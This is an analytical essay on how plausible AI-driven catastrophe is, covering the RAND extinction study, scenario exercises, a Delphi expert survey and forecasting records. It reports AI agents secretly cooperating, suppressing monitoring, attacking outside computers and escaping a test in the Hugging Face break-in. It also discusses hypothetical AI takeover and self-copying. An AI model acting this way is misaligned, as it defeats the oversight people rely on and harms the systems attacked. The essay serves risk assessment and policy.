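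A small increase in a large risk can matter a great deal. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the annual chance of nuclear war is 1 per cent and that confusion caused by AI raises it to 1.1 per cent. Over 30 years, the total risk would rise from about 26 per cent to 28 per cent. This increase would not require an AI that aimed to harm anyone. If war came, investigators might be unable to tell whether it would have happened without AI.

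In their assessment, however, Willis and colleagues saw "inadequate evidence" that the added chaos from AI would lead to a global catastrophe within 30 years. They also found no compelling evidence that AI could take power from humanity in that time, and dismissed such scenarios as thought exercises in philosophical circles.

Their emphasis on ordinary failures is more useful to a government than the extinction standard. A nuclear war that killed hundreds of millions of people would count as survivable under Vermeer's test, but it could destroy every state involved.

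### Routes that nobody has imagined

The best objection from people who fear extinction is that the RAND team could examine only routes that humans can think of. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, by the Existential Risk Observatory, argues that the researchers tried to predict the plans of something vastly more intelligent than themselves and gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to their three methods.

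The Observatory adds that an AI would not have to kill everyone to take control. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. Once in power, an AI could cause extinction by any means and at any speed.

This weakens one of the main obstacles RAND identified. An AI in control could keep people working in its power stations until it had machines to replace them, so it would not have to survive the sudden collapse that Vermeer's team describes. But the Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded. An AI would need some comparable force, or people willing to supply it.

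The argument that an AI might use methods humans can't imagine is a good reason not to treat three failed scenarios as proof of safety, but no study could answer it, because there would always be more methods that nobody had thought of. One reader replied to the Observatory that even a rogue AI would have a limited set of tools, and asked for a concrete counterexample. The Observatory concedes that calculations would do little to prove or disprove its scenario.

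### Intentions and powers without evidence

Sceptics object that the study assumes its hypothetical AI has a murderous goal and enormous powers. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a cybersecurity researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, told the Associated Press that arguments for AI doom "don't really hold water" and are "sci-fi". He thinks these arguments appeal to AI companies partly because they help with recruitment.

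*Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI risk, sets out a more detailed version. In this argument, superintelligence will probably arrive before AI can maintain itself without human infrastructure, so a superintelligence that destroyed civilisation would stop working while some people were still alive.

This objection applies most strongly to anyone who cites RAND's study as evidence that AI wants to kill people. Vermeer's team assumed that goal in order to test what was physically possible, so their findings show what might happen if an AI had the goal, not whether one ever will. The goal might also come from people. According to ABC News, the researchers still envisioned humans overseeing and carrying out the attack in the biological scenario. But very few people want to kill everyone, including themselves.

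The infrastructure argument is strong for present systems, but it depends on the order in which AI gains abilities, and an AI could wait until it had the ones it needed.

### Which assumptions have changed by late 2026

The physical limits are almost the same as in 2025. Better models have not increased the number of warheads or made it easier to hide a vast chemical industry.

The biggest change concerns deception. In 2025, Vermeer could already cite AI that schemed and deceived. Since then, OpenAI's agents have secretly cooperated, attacked outside computers and suppressed monitoring. No one can assume any longer that a hostile AI would be detected. Still, hiding from a company's monitoring for days or weeks falls far short of hiding a global campaign for years, and those agents mostly persuaded one another rather than people.

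AI can also work alone for longer, and METR's time horizons have grown steeply since March 2025. In a survey from that month, cited in Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, 76 per cent of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce general intelligence. The growth since then doesn't show whether they were right, but it makes their doubts a weaker reason to expect little from AI soon.

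AI's control of physical systems has changed less. RAND analysts have warned that millions of robots might one day be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI, but robots are not yet in use on that scale. AI still cannot maintain its own power supply and hardware, and there is no public evidence that any model has adopted human extinction as a lasting goal. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's judgement that present systems cannot cause humanity to lose control.

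Recovery planning for AI has become more practical. In 2024 Willis and colleagues considered it inapplicable because the possible pathways were so poorly defined, but the Hugging Face break-in has since given planners a real case to work from.

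## How the plausibility judgments compare, and how they can be tested

Officials, researchers and forecasters have judged the plausibility of seven pathways, of which extinction is the most extreme. The table compares their judgments in their own words.

| Pathway | Who judged it, and how | How likely they said it was | Has it happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Five Eyes cyber agencies, in an official warning; RAND Forecasting Initiative, by polling forecasters | New capabilities in "months", not years; 4 per cent for a disruptive state attack by July 2026 | Partly: real intrusions and extortion, but no known attack that crippled a country |
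| Biological attack | Shenk and colleagues, in ten exercises; Canada's intelligence staff, in a risk inventory | No likelihood from the exercises; AI "may not" overcome every barrier, according to the inventory | No known attack |
| Destabilising race | Predd and colleagues, in six exercises; Pavel and colleagues, through scenarios and interviews | No likelihood from either | Partly: companies are rushing |
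| Nuclear escalation | Payne, in 21 games between AI models; Kempkey and colleagues, by analysing proxy wars | No likelihood for real crises; "somewhat likely" that mistakes by autonomous weapons will raise the risk of a great-power war | No |
| Loss of control | Smith and colleagues, in four exercises; Hendrycks and colleagues, by argument | No likelihood from the exercises; "highly likely and the default" if AI takes over AI research at full speed | Partly: OpenAI's agents in July 2026 |
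| Seizure of power | Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in a one-day workshop | No likelihood for a seizure; "highly unlikely" that people could control the superintelligence in their scenario | No |
| Extinction | Vermeer's team at RAND, by analysing three routes | "No plausible way" through nuclear war; "cannot rule out" a pathogen | No |

Five of the seven rows include a study that gave no likelihood. The omission was often deliberate. Pavel and colleagues, for example, chose which futures to examine based on their impact.

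The likelihoods that the sources do give are for different events over different periods. Hendrycks and colleagues' "highly likely" applies only if people hand AI research to AI at full speed, whereas the forecasters' 4 per cent covered about six months and a narrow definition of an attack. The sources therefore don't support ranking loss of control far above hacking, even though "highly likely" sounds much more probable than 4 per cent.

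In the last column, the pathways that have partly occurred need few steps between a capability and some harm. An agent that can break into computers may do damage the first time it escapes a test, and companies will rush if they believe a rival is ahead, even if it isn't. Seizure of power and extinction need many more steps, and the judgements about them rest almost entirely on argument.

### What exercises can and cannot show

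Exercises are good at revealing missing plans, such as one for shutting down dangerous robots. They also reveal hidden disagreements, as when players in Two Moonshots meant different things by AGI, and show which decisions depend on a single fact, such as whether China or rogue agents carried out an attack. These findings are useful whether the event has a one in five or a one in 5,000 chance of happening.

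*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) cites the oil company Shell, whose scenario planning helped it cope with a shock much better than its competitors. But one success doesn't show how many other companies prepared for shocks that never happened.

Exercises cannot show how often an event will happen, because the organisers write it into the script. All ten Viral Uplift games began with a pandemic, so running more of them would teach researchers a lot about how officials respond to pandemics but nothing about how likely AI is to cause one.

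The choice of script also depends on judgement. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) notes that scenario analysis gives no guidance on choosing and combining the forces that drive a scenario, so the result depends largely on the participants' expertise. People who spend a day on an AI crisis exercise may already take the danger more seriously than their colleagues. Two thirds of the Robot Insurgency players came from research organisations, not government.

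Exercises run only a few times provide limited evidence, even about behaviour. Players in all four Robot Insurgency sessions spent the first turn discussing who was responsible. If only half of all such groups would do this, there would still be a 1 in 16 chance of seeing it in all four sessions.

Funding can influence which dangers researchers study, even if no funder interferes with the results. An organisation that raises money to study catastrophes will probably run more exercises about catastrophes than about software that underperforms. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review of forecasting methods, discloses that philanthropic gifts helped pay for the work and says that donors had no influence on the findings. It also discloses that language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did most of the drafting,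 under human direction. The review recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

### Detailed stories and long chains

Exercises need detail, because players can't decide how to respond to an abstraction, but detail can make an event seem more likely than it is. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend relations. The second group gave higher estimates, which can't be right, because the countries could also suspend relations without an invasion.

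One remedy is to separate the people who write the scenarios from those who estimate the odds. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method based on an American terrorism insurance programme that asks insurers to estimate their losses from invented attacks. One of these is a car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta, with the quantity of radioactive caesium and the wind direction specified. For AI, one team would describe possible catastrophes in similar detail, including what might prevent them. Independent insurance underwriters would then estimate the probability and cost of each, and both teams would repeat this regularly.

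Carpenter and colleagues want the stories because past losses are a poor guide to new dangers. Suppose familiar AI incidents happen ten times a year and cost $100 million each, or $1 billion in total. Suppose also that an attack on the power grid, which has never happened, has a one in 200 chance each year and would cost $600 billion. That risk adds $3 billion to the expected annual loss, so an analyst who relied only on past incidents would miss three quarters of the total.

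Because the underwriters would be independent, a writer's attachment to a story would not affect their estimates. But they would have no insurance claims from AI catastrophes to work from.

Dividing a pathway into steps also helps in judging its plausibility, because a pathway can be unlikely even when each step is likely. If a pathway has five steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance once the previous steps have happened, the chance of all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent.

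But a state faces several pathways at once. With three independent chains like this one, the chance that all of them fail is about 0.67³, or 30 per cent, so the chance that at least one leads to harm is about 70 per cent. In practice, chains often share steps. If all three began with the same theft of a frontier model, that chance would be about 64 per cent. Small risks also add up, since ten independent pathways with a 1 per cent chance each give a nearly 10 per cent chance that at least one leads to harm. Someone who studies one vivid scenario at a time could therefore underestimate the total danger even while overestimating the likelihood of each scenario.

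### What 272 experts estimated

A Delphi study collects expert judgements anonymously over several rounds. After each round, the experts see one another's answers and reasons and can revise their own. Anonymity makes them less likely to defer to a famous colleague, and the repetition helps clear up disagreements that come from misreading a question.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round study run between September and November 2025. Of the 272 experts recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed every round. The experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period to 2030.

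They did this for two futures. In "business as usual", governments and companies take no additional measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm for the four risks closest to the pathways above.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Closest pathway |
|---|---|---|---|
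| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | Cyberattack and biological attack, combined |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% | Seizure of power, though it also covers unequal benefits from AI |
| Competitive dynamics | 17% | 7% | Destabilising race |
| AI misalignment | About 17% | 9% | Loss of control |

Dangerous AI capabilities scored highest in the study, at 21.5 per cent under business as usual. This category is broader than nuclear escalation or extinction, for which the study has no separate figures. The experts also considered national security, information and finance among the sectors most vulnerable to AI.

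These figures are less alarming than they appear, because "catastrophic" included more than mass death. A risk qualified if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy, so a cyberattack that cost $150 billion and killed nobody would count. Forecasting tournaments that used a much stricter definition, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030.

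Combining the figures would also be a mistake. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. If the catastrophes were independent, the chance of at least one by 2030 would be at least 85 per cent. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the results this way, because they didn't ask about the combined probability and the catastrophes are probably correlated. For example, a single disaster might count under weapons, dangerous capabilities and misalignment.

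The experts may also have been more worried than their peers, because some volunteered and all rated subjects they specialised in. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than do superforecasters (people with outstanding records of predicting world events). Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but the researchers say it did not influence the analysis.

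Comparing the two futures may be more useful than looking at the absolute numbers. The experts thought that affordable measures would cut the danger from competition by more than half, but they still gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe. But the researchers described the measures in only one sentence, so the experts may have imagined quite different policies.

### How forecasts of AI progress have done

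Nobody can yet score the Delphi estimates, but many forecasts of AI capabilities can now be checked against results. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of these forecasts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

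Some forecasts greatly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would solve 32 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI had solved 94 per cent by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics was about 2054. By October 2026, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems, apparently including one of the Millennium Prize problems.

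Other forecasters did better over a shorter period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for the end of 2025 was almost exactly right on FrontierMath and close on most other tests. The exception was Cybench, which tests hacking, the skill where underestimating AI is worst for security. Forecasts for it were 20 percentage points too low.

Forecasters were also overconfident. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini asked people for ranges they were 90 per cent confident would contain the right answer. On a question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and far apart that no result could fall within more than half of them.

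Forecasts of AGI depend heavily on the wording of the question. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey with a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. A government that treated these questions as equivalent could misjudge experts' expectations by 69 years.

### Does underestimating capability mean underestimating harm?

Todd's own results suggest that greater AI capability often doesn't lead to greater real-world effects. He and most other forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and they were right, even though AI became much more capable than they had predicted. Harm also depends on whether somebody wants to cause it, whether they can get the materials, and how well others defend themselves. The number of terrorists, for example, doesn't grow in proportion to a model's knowledge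 of biology.

Capability matters more when fewer of these other conditions must also be met. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not need a hostile government, a laboratory or a paying customer. Experts had agreed only months earlier that AI could not yet undermine human control. Underestimates of capability are therefore a good reason to suspect that people have also underestimated the danger from hacking and loss of control. They are a weaker reason to suspect the same about biological weapons, and weaker still about nuclear war.

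Early arrival also lengthens the period of danger. If a capability brings a 2 per cent annual chance of disaster and arrives at the start of 2029, the risk by the end of 2030 is about 4 per cent. If it arrives two years earlier with the same annual chance, the risk is nearly 8 per cent.

The Delphi experts answered in late 2025, so they may have expected AI to improve too slowly. As specialists, they may also have overestimated extreme harm. These errors would skew their judgments in opposite directions, and nobody knows which was larger.

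### Slow adoption as protection

The best sceptical case accepts that AI is improving quickly. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people decide to use them, and organisations rearrange their work around them. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a better model speeds up the first but may have little effect on the last, particularly where mistakes have serious consequences.

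If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, people will have time to notice failures, write rules and keep control. They describe this as the median outcome and give no probabilities. They also argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

Their position has since become more conditional. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (July 2026) said that the framework holds "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as AI that improves itself. In a statement titled *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (10 November 2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and powerful models to remain widely available. They still think the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects, and they want resilience to become central to managing its risks.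 They take self-improvement seriously but doubt that it is close, partly because expert reviewers rejected the research papers that frontier agents produced in their tests.

This argument is convincing for harms that require society to hand control to AI. Replacing border officers, automating an army or running power stations without workers takes years of buying, testing and political argument. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues similarly that leaders trust their own judgement too much to defer to AI on nuclear launches, and that the public would be outraged if they did. This eases the worry about AI launching weapons, but not the worry about staff using AI to draft a president's options, which requires no new launch system.

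The argument is weaker for attackers and for AI developers themselves. Criminal gangs don't need to go through a formal purchasing process, and the Hugging Face attack began inside a developer's own tests, before anyone had adopted the model. Slow adoption can increase the danger if hospitals take years to install defences that attackers can get around with the latest model. *AI is not normal technology*, a critical reply, suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular because people would like it to be true. That may explain the essay's popularity, but it isn't evidence about whether they are right.

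### Can anyone put a number on extinction?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a sound estimate needs either similar past events or a reliable theory, and that neither exists for extinction from AI. In a 2022 tournament, the median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 per cent among AI experts and 0.38 per cent among superforecasters, after the two groups had spent months trying to persuade each other.

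A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't show whether to trust their estimate of a rare danger. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability, and another who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1 per cent. The second would put a one-in-a-million danger at 1 per cent, 10,000 times too high. Yet the two would give identical answers to almost every question, and their scores on the rest would barely differ. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first was better.

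This is a strong objection to basing policy on a figure such as 3 per cent, but it doesn't show that the true figure is low. One reader replied that the same uncertainty applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor view forecasts of measurable milestones, such as test results and economic effects, more favourably because forecasters can build a track record on them.

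### Planning for the worst case

Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, argue that American leaders could see many of the forces behind the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but mostly failed to plan for the most difficult forms those events could take. These leaders then had to rebuild their strategies in a hurry. Sarma and colleagues add that militaries don't wait for agreement on the probability of a war over Taiwan before they plan for one, and that plans for hard cases often provide tools for easier ones.

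The possibility of irreversible harm strengthens the case for precaution. Governments usually improve safety after accidents, but *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) points out that nobody could learn from an existential catastrophe. CNAS (2025) argues that policymakers should take precautions before it is too late, despite uncertainty about AGI.

There are many worst cases, and preparing for one can make another worse. Back-up data centres, for example, could also keep a rogue AI running. A chance of only five per cent justifies a written plan more easily than a permanent ban or a crash programme.

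Kapoor and colleagues call for resilience and Chorev and Predd call for preparation, but both groups would support stronger cyberdefences, outbreak detection and emergency plans. They disagree mainly about measures that would be expensive if the danger turned out to be small, such as halting AI development.

### Testing a pathway one step at a time

Governments can make some of those expensive decisions depend on evidence. Sarma and colleagues recommend choosing observable triggers in advance, such as AI finishing software projects that take several weeks or automating more than half of AI research. The first may happen soon. If METR's 27-hour time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach 80 hours, or two working weeks, in about May 2027. Even then, AI would complete tasks of that length only half the time, and the measure covers only tasks with checkable answers, so a useful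 trigger has to specify a success rate and a kind of task.

Sarma and colleagues also want forecasts to show how decisions would change the outcome. If an event has a 20 per cent chance without a new safeguard and a 12 per cent chance with it, a minister needs both estimates to decide whether to adopt the safeguard.

The same approach can test long pathways without waiting for a disaster. Forecasters could estimate the chance that the next step happens within a year, such as agents copying themselves to outside computers and continuing to run after their developer has ended the test. After enough such forecasts, researchers could compare the estimates with what happened. A pathway of five steps, each rated at 80 per cent, has a chance of about 33 per cent. If steps with that rating happened only half the time, the chance would be about 3 per cent, and if they happened 95 per cent of the time,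 it would be about 77 per cent. The early results might still be a poor guide to the later steps, especially if governments reacted to the warning.
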